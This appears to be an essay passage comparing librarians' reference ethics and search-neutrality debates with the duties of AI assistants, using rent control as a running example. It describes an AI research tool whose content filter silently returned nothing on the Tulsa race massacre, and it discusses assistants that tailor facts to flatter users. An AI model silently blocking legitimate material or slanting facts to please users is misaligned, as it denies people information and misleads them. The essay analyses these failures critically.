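The rule assumes a person who had convictions before taking the job and can set them aside at work. A language model has no earlier convictions, because the training that makes it useful also gives it whatever leanings it has. The developer therefore has to take on the self-scrutiny that Bunge recommends, and find the leanings by testing. Developers' own convictions can also get into the guidelines, where they will look like professional duty.

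Bunge treats financial interests the same way as beliefs. A librarian who also works for a publisher should tell users so when recommending the publisher's products. By that standard, a landlords' association that runs a housing chatbot would have to tell tenants that it runs the chatbot and has instructed it to argue against rent control.

### Sources but not advice

A tenant asks a reference librarian whether the landlord may raise the rent by 8%. The librarian will find the ordinance, show the tenant how to check that it is current, and may suggest a legal clinic, but by long custom won't say whether the increase is legal. Librarians handle medical questions the same way, offering a textbook or a reliable guide but no diagnosis.

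Bunge bases this custom on competence, since librarians are trained to find information but not to tell people what a statute means for their case. He suggests that they avoid giving information they can't confirm in a source, and that they separate finding a text from interpreting it or recommending a course of action. He admits the line is often fine, since explaining how to use a legal index can become explaining an entry in it. He also wants librarians to be candid about the kind of help they are giving, and cites a law librarian who warned against leaving a user with the impression that "This is the law".

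An assistant can't follow this custom and still do what people use it for. When someone asks about the 8%, it will usually read the ordinance and apply it. Even a summary is an interpretation. Whether an assistant should keep each part of the librarians' rule depends on the reason for that part.

The argument from competence depends on how capable the models are, which changes. If a model reads housing law as accurately as a housing lawyer, lack of skill is no longer a reason for it not to answer. In its guidance on AI, the ALA gives legal and medical advice as examples of uses for which AI "is not a good fit", and it will have to keep checking that judgment against newer models. The argument from candour holds however good the models get. A tenant should know which text the answer relies on, how recent it is and whether a qualified person has looked at it. Under their professional guidelines,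 reference librarians should name their sources for much the same reason, so that users can judge the authority of an answer and go back to it later.

The custom of handing over books without interpreting them also made neutrality easier for librarians, who never had to say which of two economists was right about rent control. An assistant that summarizes both economists has to decide how to present their disagreement, and library practice offers little guidance because librarians avoided that problem.

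### Hauptman's experiment

In 1976, Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested how far librarians would take their duty to the user. *Information Ethics, A Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) reports that he visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to look like a person of questionable character. At each one, he made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, then asked for information on building a bomb that could destroy a house. None of the thirteen librarians declined on ethical grounds.

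Hauptman concluded that the librarians had followed their professional code without thinking and failed to make their own ethical judgment. His conclusion drew the attention of many colleagues. In his introduction to *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991), he recalled that librarians had published almost nothing on ethics before his experiment and a great deal by the end of the 1980s.

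Crowe and Anthes, in *The Academic Librarian and Information Technology*, criticized his method because the librarians didn't know they were taking part in research. They still agreed with him that a librarian's duty to provide information could give way to preventing a crime, just as doctors have to report gunshot wounds and some contagious diseases even though they owe their patients confidentiality. But they doubted that the thirteen had behaved unethically, because the librarians had done what they usually did and probably hadn't noticed that they were facing an ethical question.

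Bunge thought Hauptman had misdescribed the conflict. If librarians may refuse questions on personal ethical grounds, a librarian who objects to birth control may refuse questions about it. Bunge saw a conflict between two professional duties, a special one to the user and a general one to everyone else, and he offered several ways to weigh them.

- How likely is harm? A vague suspicion is too little, but a librarian who has reasonably clear knowledge that the user intends a crime or an injury may refuse.
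- How serious would it be? Librarians hand out city directories although someone could use an address to harass a person, and the same librarians would act differently if they expected violence.
- What would refusing do to the service? Students who think a librarian will report them for taking shortcuts on their homework may stop asking for help.
- Would the librarian do the same in the next similar case?

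Bunge's tests don't clearly settle whether the thirteen librarians acted properly. Hauptman had tried to look suspicious, but he hadn't said he meant to hurt anyone, and a novelist or a worried neighbour might have asked the same thing. The librarians could have asked what the information was for, as is ordinary in a reference interview. They would have learned more from his answer than from his appearance.

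Hauptman's position was less one-sided than the experiment suggests. In his later list of what makes reference service ethical, which Luo reproduces in *Ethical Issues in Reference*, he tells librarians not to sacrifice everything to provide information, but also to serve everyone equally and keep their personal commitments out of their service.

Other researchers tried similar requests and paid more attention to the quality of the help. Robert Dowd asked about an illegal drug and subtitled his 1989 article "Yet Another Unobtrusive Test of Reference Performance". *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Južnič, 2001) tested whether librarians in Slovenian public libraries would be reluctant to help with three disturbing subjects. It attributed the results more to the quality of reference service than to ethical difficulties. Such tests are hard to interpret because a short, unhelpful answer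 may come from the librarian's disapproval or lack of skill.

Requests like Hauptman's also seem to be a small part of the job. When Luo surveyed 212 American reference librarians, most of them at universities, they most often reported ethical problems involving copyright and privacy. Although almost 64% said they were moderately or very familiar with the ALA's code, only about a quarter used it to resolve such problems. Most asked a supervisor or a colleague. Luo recruited the librarians through professional email lists, so the figures may not hold for all reference librarians.

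### Refusing one person and refusing everyone

A librarian decides whether to help one person at a time, but a developer sets a rule for everyone who sends a similar request. Suppose one in every 100,000 people who ask a certain question means harm. A librarian who hears it twice in a career can reasonably help both times. A developer whose model receives it a million times should expect about ten users who mean harm and 999,990 who don't.

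Bunge's test of likelihood doesn't settle the developer's case, because some harm is nearly certain across all the requests but very unlikely in any one of them. The developer has to give more weight to how serious the harm would be. If ten people in a million would use working instructions to build a bomb, that is a good reason to refuse the other 999,990 as well. On most subjects, an answer would help ten people with bad intentions do little that they couldn't have done anyway.

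How much help the user gets also matters. John Swan, a librarian who debated Hauptman, said that "reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". That is a good defence of handing over a chemistry book, but a weaker defence of an assistant that can write out the steps and correct the user's mistakes. A developer can reasonably allow an assistant to explain how a kind of weapon works but forbid it to help build one, even though a librarian might give the same book to a user who wants to understand the weapon and a user who wants to build it.

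None of this justifies refusing political questions. Bunge had in mind crimes and injuries to other people. Writing an essay against rent control is neither, even if the essay helps to repeal a law that some tenants depend on.

Bunge adds that librarians who limit their help should still treat the user with honesty and courtesy. For an assistant, honesty means saying that it has declined to help. If it instead writes a deliberately weak case for rent control, the user may conclude that no better case exists.

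### When a description takes a side

Librarians have had to choose contested words most often in their catalogues. In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), Sanford Berman, a cataloguer known for his radicalism, reviewed the Library of Congress's subject headings for groups of people, which libraries across the country copy. He objected to "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril", among many others. A reader could find books of all kinds under either heading, but had to use a hostile description of the people in them to find them. A library could therefore be neutral in choosing books and still take a side in how it described them.

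The best-known recent case is the subject heading "Illegal aliens". Students at Dartmouth College campaigned against it, and in 2016 the Library of Congress said it would drop it. Republicans in Congress objected that the phrase appeared in federal law and that the change was political. The Library kept the heading until 2021, when it replaced it with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". Each side thought the other's term implied an argument, and both were right, because "illegal" puts the breach of the law first and "noncitizens" leaves it out. A cataloguer still has to choose a term, because readers need one to search under.

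Cataloguers can make their choice of term matter less by adding cross-references, which send a reader from one term to another. Similarly, an assistant can use the user's term, or mention once that the two camps use different words and then use the plainer one. It has to do this far more often than a cataloguer, though, since nearly every sentence about a political subject describes somebody.

The ALA also has a rule about labels on library materials, which it treats as part of its Library Bill of Rights. It accepts directional labels that are neutral about viewpoint and help people find things, such as stickers for mysteries or large print. It opposes prejudicial labels, which warn people away from a work because somebody has judged its content or its author's views unsuitable. The label's purpose matters more than its wording. Under this rule, a library could label a book against rent control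 "housing policy" but not "controversial."

The distinction between directional and prejudicial labels is useful for the notes and warnings that assistants attach to their answers. An assistant that writes "This study comes from a landlords' association" helps the reader judge the study, while one that writes "Be careful, this source promotes a harmful view" tells the reader what to think of the source before they have seen it. Directional labels can also become prejudicial if an assistant uses them unevenly. If it mentions who funded the studies against rent control but not who funded the others, each note may be accurate while the set of notes favours one side. A developer can check for this by swapping the positions in a question and seeing whether the warnings change.

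Many disclaimers concern the answer itself, such as a note that the law may have changed or that the user should see a lawyer. Librarians have good reason to approve of these, since Bunge asks for the same candour about the limits of the help. But when such disclaimers appear under every answer, they become a nuisance and people probably stop reading them.

The rule is harder for an assistant to apply because an assistant is responsible for the accuracy of its content in a way that a library isn't. If it repeats a false claim about rents, it should say that the claim is false and give the evidence. Doing so means judging the claim, but it doesn't require a warning about the people who believe it.

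### AI tools inside libraries

Libraries have started to buy AI research assistants, which can bring in restrictions that no librarian chose. In 2025 the librarian Aaron Tay described one such commercial tool that returned nothing on some sensitive subjects, including the Tulsa race massacre of 1921. Tay attributed this to a content filter in the language-model service the vendor had used to build the tool, and a filter like that fails Asheim's test.

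An empty results page is also worse than an open refusal. Hauptman's librarians could have told him they wouldn't help, but a student who searches for a massacre and finds nothing will probably think the library has nothing on it, or that scholars haven't written about it. The ALA tells libraries to oppose AI tools that suppress or label material in ways that undermine intellectual freedom or narrow the range of viewpoints. A library can only do that if somebody notices that material is missing, which is difficult when the tool doesn't show that it has blocked anything.

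*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would treat library users equally. Six models answered emails as a university librarian. Each email contained one of three routine questions, about a special collection, the name of a sports team or the population of a city in two different years. The sender's name hinted at sex and race, and a closing line gave a role, such as undergraduate, professor or outside user. Five models produced 2,500 replies each, and Gemini produced 1,976.

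The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups, to guess the sender's group from the words of the reply. If a model writes the same way to everyone, the guesses should be right about as often as chance, which is 50% for the two sexes and 16.7% for the six racial and ethnic groups or the six roles. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the simplest of three classifiers scored. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

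| Model | Race or ethnicity | Sex | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.93* | 5.00* | 10.05* |
| Ministral | 1.37 | 1.40 | 5.05* |
| Gemma 2 | −0.31 | 0.32 | 12.25* |
| GPT-4o | −0.23 | −0.04 | 12.97* |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.45 | −0.36 | 32.97* |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 17.62* |

Llama's replies to women and men differed mainly in their use of the word "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. The difference by race was tiny, and the researchers couldn't trace it to any particular word. All six models wrote differently to people in different roles. The best classifier guessed the person's role correctly from Claude's replies more than half the time.

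Wang and colleagues regard the differences by role as professional courtesy. Some probably are, such as a more formal closing for a professor. But counting words can't show whether the professor also got more help. Bunge would object if the professor got extra help because of status, but would allow it for a confused user.

A second audit, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), covered public libraries as well. It tested three of the same models, all of which a library could run on its own computers. The new emails asked for help scanning a signed form, uploading a résumé or getting back into an email account. The audit found no compelling evidence of differences by race. It found a difference by sex in only one model and one setting, again because of a greeting.

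These results are encouraging but have some limits. The names are a weak signal, since few surnames indicate "two or more races", one of the six categories. A model could react strongly to some names and the classifiers could still fail to identify the categories. The 2026 audit also acknowledges that replies with similar wording may differ in accuracy or depth. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so a library choosing one today would need to run the test again.

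The comparison with human librarians is unclear because the evidence on how equally they treat people is mixed. In a 2006 study, virtual reference services gave less complete and less courteous replies to senders with African American or Arab-sounding names. A later test of 24 academic libraries in England found that a Black African persona received the worst service. But two accounts of a third study, from 2023, disagree. According to one, a sender with an African name got the least helpful service, while the other describes the service as largely equitable.

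The audits also provide very little evidence about viewpoints, because explaining how to upload a résumé doesn't require a political opinion. They test neutrality of access, the part of library neutrality that hardly anyone disputes. To test neutrality of wording, researchers would have to ask the same models about rent control and compare what a professor and an outside user learn from the replies.

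The ALA opposes using chatbots to replace reference staff, however well they do on such tests. Its guidance says that reference work needs judgment, empathy and accountability, and that users should always have a clear path to a human. The ALA also has jobs to protect, and says openly that libraries should not use AI to justify staff cuts, but its argument about accountability may still be right. A user who gets a bad answer at the desk can complain to the librarian's manager, but a library that installs a vendor's chatbot may be unable to find out why it gave a bad one.

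The guidance also gives librarians new work. They should treat AI output as a draft and use the reference interview to help people check an assistant's claims against sources they trust. They should also regularly review AI search and recommendation features for patterns that make particular viewpoints harder to find, which requires some idea of what a fair ranking would look like.

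## Can a ranking be neutral?

Critics of search engines have tried since 2000 to describe a fair ranking. That year, Introna and Nissenbaum's *Shaping the Web* argued that search engines systematically favour some kinds of website over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident.

One of these accidents happened because search engines of the time relied heavily on the number of other pages linking to a page as a sign of its relevance. Phillips-Brown (2023) explains in *Algorithmic neutrality* that pages featuring dominant voices tend to collect more links than pages featuring minority voices, so the count makes them look more relevant than they are. A tenants' group with a thorough page on rent control could rank below a thin article in a national property magazine, even though nobody at the search engine was biased against tenants.

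Introna and Nissenbaum thought this kind of bias would narrow a medium that people valued for its openness, and they doubted that the market would correct it. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a searcher who never sees the tenants' page has no reason to switch to a search engine that would have shown it. Goldman, in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, agreed that search engines skew what people see, as other media companies do, but he thought users benefited because the skew came from tailoring results to them. The "winner-take-all" effect troubled him most. Granka (2010), a researcher at Google, later reviewed which of the early worries still applied and called for a new way to measure diversity online.

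*Federal Search Commission?*, by the legal scholars Pasquale and Bracha (2007), argues that the law should limit how far search engines can manipulate their results. The commission in the title would regulate search roughly as the Federal Communications Commission regulates broadcasting and telephones. The paper compares search engines with cable networks, phone books and companies that collect personal data, and argues that the First Amendment would not prevent regulation, a question courts have since considered.

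Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, complained that Pasquale and Bracha wrote mainly about a company deliberately burying a particular site for a bad reason. That problem is much narrower than the problem with links, which can arise without bad intentions. A commission that looked only for bad intentions would miss the problem with links.

### Foundem's complaint

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On June 26, 2006, Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s. It kept its high rankings on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and was at one point hailed as the best comparison site in the UK. The Raffs then started the campaign for search neutrality. Under the campaign's 2009 definition, which Phillips-Brown quotes, a search engine could have no editorial policy except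 that its results be "based solely on relevance".

Adam Raff complained publicly that Google had "disappeared" his company. *Dilemmas of Domination Google Faces* (2009) took the complaint seriously but predicted that Google would say entirely neutral ranking practices had produced the result. Nobody outside Google could check that answer, because the company kept its ranking methods secret.

The complaint depends on how other search engines ranked Foundem. Their rankings suggest that the site hadn't become worse in June 2006, but they can't show that Google was wrong to rank it lower, since search engines can reasonably rank the same site differently. Foundem also competed with one of Google's own services, which gave Google a motive. That is some reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what Google's engineers did. Investigators in the European competition case that followed could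 demand documents, but the Raffs had only the rankings, so they had to argue from a general principle about how search engines should behave.

### Eight meanings of search neutrality

*Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, examines eight proposed principles of neutrality and rejects all of them as a basis for regulation. Grimmelmann argued that search involves guessing what very different people want, while a regulator needs an objective standard for judging those guesses. He still thought the law should apply to search engines, and named antitrust, copyright and stealth marketing as proper subjects for it.

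*No Search Neutrality, Please*, Kevin Kelly's post on The Technium, goes through the eight principles and the objection to each. The table summarizes the principles, and its last column shows whether each objection becomes stronger or weaker when a system writes an answer instead of listing pages.

| Meaning | What a search engine should do | The objection, applied to written answers |
|---|---|---|
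| Equality | Not differentiate among websites | Stronger |
| Objectivity | Return only correct results | Weaker on facts |
| Bias | Not distort the information landscape | Stronger |
| Traffic | Not cut off sites that depend on visitors | Weaker |
| Relevance | Maximize users' satisfaction | Stronger |
| Self-interest | Not trade on its own account | About the same |
| Transparency | Disclose its ranking algorithms | Weaker for written rules, stronger for the model |
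| Manipulation | Rank by general rules, never site by site | Weaker on opinions, the same on sources |

Equality is the easiest definition of neutrality to dismiss, because people use a search engine to differentiate among sites, and only one result can come first. A supporter could reply that equality means judging every site by the same criteria, and that the search engine could choose at random between pages that do equally well.

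Even a random choice favours somebody. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six, each candidate has a one-in-six chance, but the Democrats together have only a one-in-three chance of getting the interview. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both.

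A results page eases this problem because it has room for all six interviews, though somebody still has to order them. A short written answer may have room for only one or two. Suppose six equally good economists have written about rent control, four against and two in favour. If an answer gives each camp half the space, each supporter gets twice as much room as each opponent, but if it gives each economist the same space, the opponents together get twice as much room as the supporters. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, so the objection is stronger for a short answer than for a results page.

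The objectivity proposal would require search engines to return only correct results. Grimmelmann thought it among the worst of the proposals because it would let regulators dictate what people may see. When Foundem's supporters pointed to its ranking on other search engines, he asked, "Who is to say that Yahoo! was right and Google was wrong?" Goldman's *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* includes his related argument that people who want Google to steer users towards views unlike their own are asking for results they consider correct, not for neutrality. He was right, so although viewpoint diversity may be worth having, its supporters have to defend it on grounds other than neutrality.

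The objection is less convincing when the dispute is about facts. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page on which the neo-Nazi group Stormfront denied that it did. Google's spokesperson explained that algorithms calculate a page's relevance to a query. Phillips-Brown accepts that the page was relevant, since a claim and its denial both bear on whether the claim is true. But a search engine can be designed to promote truth as well as relevance, and then the page's falsehoods are a reason to rank it low. Google later stopped ranking the page at all because of them.

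A standard of correctness is easier to apply to a written answer than to a ranking. A search engine that lists Stormfront's page isn't denying the Holocaust, but an assistant that repeats the page's claim is, and the claim is false whatever the reader wanted it for. The objection still holds for emphasis, because there is no correct answer to whether a paragraph on rent control should begin with tenants or with new construction.

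People who accuse search engines of bias often assume that results should reflect an undistorted picture of the web. Grimmelmann replied that the web is heavily commercial and full of spam, so a search engine that added nothing of its own would reproduce the commercialism and the spam. Critics can avoid this objection by comparing the results with what the searcher was looking for instead of the whole web. Safiya Noble showed that searches for "Black girls" returned highly sexualized pages even to people who weren't looking for them. That was a fault on any reasonable view of what those people wanted, and the major search engines eventually fixed it. Phillips-Brown notes that in mid-2024 the same search engines still returned such pages for "Thai girls" and "Argentinian girls".

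An assistant that tried to reflect the web would do even worse. If it gave each view as much room as it gets online, a property company with a thousand web pages would get more room than an economist with one careful study. An assistant also has more ways to distort than a search engine does. *Does Google shape what we know?* contrasts search engines, which channel people's attention, with other media, which supply the content, and an assistant does both.

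The traffic principle would protect sites like Foundem, which never recovered the visitors it lost. Grimmelmann saw no reason why a site should keep its place once the search company thinks users would prefer another, and he pointed out that the company's own judgment will change over time. Instead of a guaranteed ranking, a supporter could ask that sites that depend on a dominant search engine get notice of a large demotion, a reason for it and a way to appeal. The Raffs would have learned a good deal from this, though spammers would appeal too, and somebody would have to pay for the reviews.

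When an AI search tool writes an answer, a site can lose visitors because its content is good. The tool may choose a city's housing page as the best source, take the facts from it and leave the reader no reason to click. The objection doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that a site loses visitors because users would rather go elsewhere. Users can be harmed too, because a site that nobody visits may stop publishing the facts that later answers need.

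### Relevance

The remaining principles partly depend on what relevance means. Search engines already compete to maximize users' satisfaction. Grimmelmann objected to a rule requiring them to do so, arguing that a regulator can't measure relevance well enough to enforce it.

Phillips-Brown goes further and argues that nobody can rank pages by relevance alone. Take two pages about hurricanes. The first explains in detail how hurricanes form, then covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, which killed few people. The second explains only briefly how they form, then covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page gives more information about hurricanes, but the second covers a better-known storm and a more similar kind of disaster. Each is more relevant in some respect, and relevance alone doesn't determine how much weight each respect should get. The search engine still has to put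 one page first, so it must choose the weights for some other reason, such as cost or a view about what people ought to know.

A searcher's purpose may settle how much each topic should count in a ranking, but people often search without a definite purpose. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. Someone asking the priest's question needs pages about Sutton's character, while someone asking the question Sutton answered needs pages about the profits and risks of bank robbery. By contrast, a child who is just curious about hurricanes hasn't decided how much Katrina matters, and curiosity alone doesn't settle how high to rank pages about it.

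The argument assumes that in some such cases neither page is more relevant overall, which most philosophers would accept but some dispute. If the argument works, no search engine is completely neutral, but some complaints about bias may still be justified. Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways other values can affect a ranking. They can complement relevance by deciding the order of pages when relevance doesn't, or they can override it. A company that buries a highly relevant exposé of a politician it supports has overridden relevance, and could have avoided doing so. When a value only complements relevance, critics can still ask whether it was a good value to use and which sites it disadvantaged. For instance, if a company chose its weights because they were easy to compute, and Black-owned businesses fell in the rankings as a result, those businesses would have a fair complaint.

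This is a good answer to Grimmelmann, because a regulator doesn't need to know the right order to see that some orders are wrong. If one page is better than another in every respect, every set of weights ranks it higher, and a search engine's operator should have to explain a result that reverses the two. Few pairs of pages will be that clear, though. For the rest, the regulator would need to know how the search engine itself rated them.

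Phillips-Brown rightly says the argument also applies to search engines that answer directly. An answer about rent control has to weigh displaced tenants against unbuilt flats, and we can't decide how to weigh them by asking what is relevant. User satisfaction is an even worse target for such answers than for rankings, because a reader who gets one paragraph instead of a list of results has nothing to compare it with and may be satisfied even if it is wrong.

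### Self-interest, transparency and manipulation

Few people think a search engine should secretly sell its rankings. Grimmelmann agreed that search engines should disclose commercial relationships that affect their rankings, but he thought ordinary law could require this without a theory of neutrality. He was also less concerned than Google's rivals about its flight and shopping results. *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012) argues that it makes sense for a general search engine to offer its own specialized results, and that users benefit immediately.

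Crane, in *After Search Neutrality*, suggests distinguishing between promoting one's own services and demoting those of rivals. Such a rule might let Google put its flight search at the top but forbid it to push Expedia down for being a competitor. Promoting one service also moves the others down, but a rival that drops one place is harmed much less than one that drops seventy.

The line between promoting one service and leaving out others is harder to draw in a written answer. An assistant that recommends one booking service and stops has done both. Disclosure is still the right remedy, as Grimmelmann said, but it has to make clear which words the money affected. A search engine can put "Ad" beside a paid result, but an assistant whose whole paragraph favours a sponsor needs to say so in the paragraph.

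The Raffs' difficulty finding out what had happened to them is a strong argument for transparency. Grimmelmann answered that if Google published its algorithm, spammers would be the first to use it. Google could show it only to a regulator, but then officials would have to understand what small details in the code do, and he thought their record with other digital technologies was discouraging. Matt Cutts, who worked on search quality at Google, recommended Grimmelmann's essay in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, quoting its point that users need search engines to protect them from abusive sites. Cutts had an obvious interest, but spam was a real problem.

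A reader commenting on *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the blog post that announced the essay, suggested that search engines could disclose an algorithm after a delay, first to a growing group of auditors and eventually to everyone. Spammers would gain little from an old version, and the Raffs could have learned in 2009 what Google did in 2006. This approach would work less well for any part of the algorithm that stays the same for years.

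For assistants, the answer depends on what the developer discloses. Spammers can do little with written guidelines such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, but they could exploit details of how an AI search tool picks its sources. The doubt about regulators' competence is stronger if the developer discloses the model itself, because its billions of internal numbers don't include a rule about rent control that an official could read. An official would probably learn more by asking the assistant a few hundred questions.

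The last principle would stop search engines from raising or lowering particular sites by hand. Grimmelmann replied that manipulating results is what a search engine does, and that users want it done well. A ban on individual action would also keep the company from dealing quickly with a spammer who had found a loophole. This is a strong objection to a complete ban but a weaker one to a record-keeping requirement, which would let the company act against a single site if it wrote down the reason and treated the next such site the same way. The requirement wouldn't protect spammers, but a company that acted on a grudge would have to record that motive or lie about it.

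Developers sometimes need to make individual corrections too. If a model keeps repeating a false accusation against a named person, the developer should fix that case without waiting for a general rule. The developer may also have to exclude a site that publishes thousands of pages to influence AI search. But spam doesn't justify a special instruction to treat one politician leniently, or to make the case against rent control sound weaker than the case for it. On matters of opinion, developers lose little by following a general rule, and any exceptions they make deserve suspicion.

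### Conduits, editors and advisors

If neutrality can't define what search engines owe people, we need another standard. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann began with the two theories that dominated the legal debate. Under the first, a search engine is a conduit that passively carries what websites say, like a telephone network, and under the second, it is an editor with its own opinions, like a newspaper. He thought both theories treated users as a passive audience, and proposed seeing a search engine instead as an advisor that helps people find what they are looking for.

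*What to Do About Google?*, a 2013 column in *Communications of the ACM*, compares three views of search engines using two imaginary restaurants. Someone searches for a restaurant nearby, and Google lists Dave's Diner above Le Snoot, which the critics prefer. If Google is a conduit, Le Snoot can complain of discrimination. If Google is an editor, the order is its opinion, and the government can't change it, just as it can't choose a newspaper's front page. If Google is an advisor, the order depends on what the person wants to eat, and many people prefer a grilled cheese sandwich to heavy French cooking.

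An advisor in this theory has both rights and duties. A law that put Le Snoot back at the top of the ranking would make it harder for the person who wanted the sandwich to find one, so the law should leave honest differences of judgement alone. But a hotel guest would be furious to learn that the concierge recommended Le Snoot because its chef had paid a bribe.

Grimmelmann concluded that the law should ensure that users have access to high-quality search engines and that those search engines are loyal to them. Loyalty means that a search engine's operator may not deliberately mislead users about its own judgement. It doesn't require correct rankings, since he thought no ranking was objectively correct. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), he simplified the test to whether the operator is returning results that it thinks are less relevant to users than others it knows of.

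This test would have given the Raffs a clear question: did Google think users would want Foundem in third place and put it in the 70s anyway? They could have answered it without proving that Foundem deserved third place, but they would still have needed Google's records.

*Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (2013), a set of notes on a workshop held that year, records that the law professor Jane Bambauer wondered whether Google would ever fail such a test, and whether anyone would know if it did. She also raised a real case, Google's decision in August 2012 to start using large numbers of copyright complaints against a site as a signal in its rankings. Grimmelmann agreed that this thwarted what users were trying to do, and that neither a legal requirement nor users' interests had motivated it. He called it a hard point, but didn't think the change would ultimately fail his test, because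 of the influence of copyright law. His difficulty suggests that the test needs a list of acceptable reasons for ignoring what users want, which he hadn't supplied.

Bambauer also asked where the duty of loyalty would stop. If trust is enough to create it, the review site Yelp might owe it too. The Communications of the ACM column partly answers this by saying that the duty is weaker where advice isn't personalized. For example, a joke review on Amazon needn't help every shopper. By this measure, assistants should owe more loyalty than search engines, because they answer one person's question in detail and often know what that person said earlier.

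A later version of the theory seems to fit assistants less well. *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025) sorts the services that carry speech by what they do for listeners. Email delivers a message to a chosen person, YouTube hosts videos for anyone who looks for them, and a search engine selects and suggests things its users might want. The article accepts that delivery and hosting services may sometimes have to carry speakers they would rather not. All these services handle other people's speech, whereas an assistant writes its own answers. This makes an assistant more like the concierge than a search engine is, because a concierge also answers in their own words.

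The theory relies on people choosing what they hear, so its case for trusting users to choose is weaker when the service makes part of the choice. *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), a response to the article, opens with Justice Powell's remark that "we are inescapably captive audiences for many purposes". He was writing about drive-in cinema screens that passers-by could see from the street. Someone who types a question into Google and gets an AI Overview is captive to a lesser degree, because they chose the question but not the written answer.

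### Loyalty without a list of results

The loyalty test compares a search company's own estimate of how relevant each page is with the order it shows. An assistant usually has no such ranking of finished answers. It doesn't write every possible paragraph about rent control, score them all and then show the user a lower-scoring one. Without a ranking, it is hard to say what a dishonest answer would misreport.

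Some cases are still easy to judge. An AI search tool ranks pages before it writes, so if it scores a housing study as highly relevant and then leaves it out to please an advertiser, the original test applies. The landlords' association that secretly instructs its chatbot to argue against rent control is like the concierge with the envelope. Developers also compare versions of a model before releasing one, so a company that found one version more accurate but released another because it kept people chatting longer would know it could have served them better.

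An assistant gives the user a finished paragraph instead of a list of results, and the nearest substitute for that list is the answer the same assistant gives to somebody else. A tester can ask whether rent control reduces new building, first with no personal details, then as a tenant who supports the policy and again as a landlord who opposes it. The examples and the tone may reasonably change. If the reported effect on building changes too, the assistant has given at least one of these people an account that differs from its ordinary one, for no reason connected with housing. Answers vary a little each time anyway, so the tester has to repeat the questions many times. Unlike the Raffs' test, though, this one needs no access to company secrets.

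It can't show that anybody meant to mislead. Rebecca Tushnet, another law professor at the workshop, thought Grimmelmann put too much weight on intention. She asked why a thermometer that shows scalding water as warm should get the protection given to free speech, and gave bad Google map directions as another example of information that misleads without anyone being insincere. Grimmelmann's view works better for rankings, where there may be no fact to get wrong. An assistant that tells a tenant the wrong legal limit on a rent increase is more like the thermometer, because the tenant needs accuracy as well as loyalty.

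An AI assistant's tendency to tailor facts to the user may begin as an accident of training. But intention becomes relevant again once the developer knows about the tendency, because a company that has measured it and keeps selling the assistant as objective can no longer call it an accident.

### When the user wants agreement

An advisor is supposed to help people get what they want, and some people want to hear that they are right. Grimmelmann held that users know best what they want and need, and he opposed making search engines push other views on them. On his theory, a person who searches for "why rent control works" should get pages on why it works.

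This does limited harm in a search engine because the person chose the search words and each page names its publisher, who may be an obvious supporter. An assistant can do something similar if the user asks for the best case for rent control, since the user will know that the case is one-sided.

It is different when a tenant asks whether rent control works, clearly hoping for a yes, because the tenant is asking for a judgement. If the assistant would tell anyone else that the evidence is mixed, saying yes misleads the tenant about its assessment, which is a kind of deception by Grimmelmann's own test. A good concierge will send a guest to a cheap diner without bringing up fine cooking, but shouldn't say that the diner passed its health inspection just because the guest wants to eat there.

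Bunge's rule that users decide on values while librarians judge the sources helps here. An assistant that follows it can be loyal to the tenant's values and still tell them facts they don't want to hear. If the tenant says outright that they only want support, the assistant can offer sympathy or the arguments on their side, as long as it doesn't present those as its view of the evidence.

In one respect, a concierge who takes a chef's bribe is a poor comparison for an assistant that agrees too readily. The hotel guest would be angry to learn of the bribe, because the chef's interests conflict with the guest's wishes. The assistant's user is pleased by the agreement and may come back more often, which also suits the company. The user has no reason to complain, and a competitor can't easily win customers by telling them that they are wrong.

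So users' satisfaction can't be the only test of loyalty. Tushnet also raised this problem at the workshop, when she asked how many of the professors present would want to be judged on student evaluations alone. A developer that judged its assistant only by users' ratings would have the same problem, so it would also need to check the answers against the evidence, including answers that users liked.

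## What did competition and advertising law ask of search engines?

Regulators in the United States and Europe have investigated search engines for more than twenty years. They have asked search engines to show users which results are paid for, and dominant ones not to use special rules to put their own services ahead of rivals', but they have mostly not asked for general neutrality. Recently, some regulators have added that a dominant search engine shouldn't require publishers to supply content for its AI answers as a condition of appearing in search.

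These duties mainly protect shoppers and competing businesses. An AI assistant that slants the evidence on rent control breaks none of them unless money is involved. But regulators had to work out how to tell when a company was choosing what to show people to benefit itself, and developers of AI assistants can have the same motive.

### Labels for paid results

In July 2001 the advocacy group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer-protection and competition law. It accused seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, of putting advertisements into search results without saying so. The FTC staff's reply, *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002), distinguishes paid placement, in which a site pays for a higher position, from paid inclusion, in which it pays to get into the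 index or to have its pages checked sooner or more often. Paid inclusion might not affect a site's rank.

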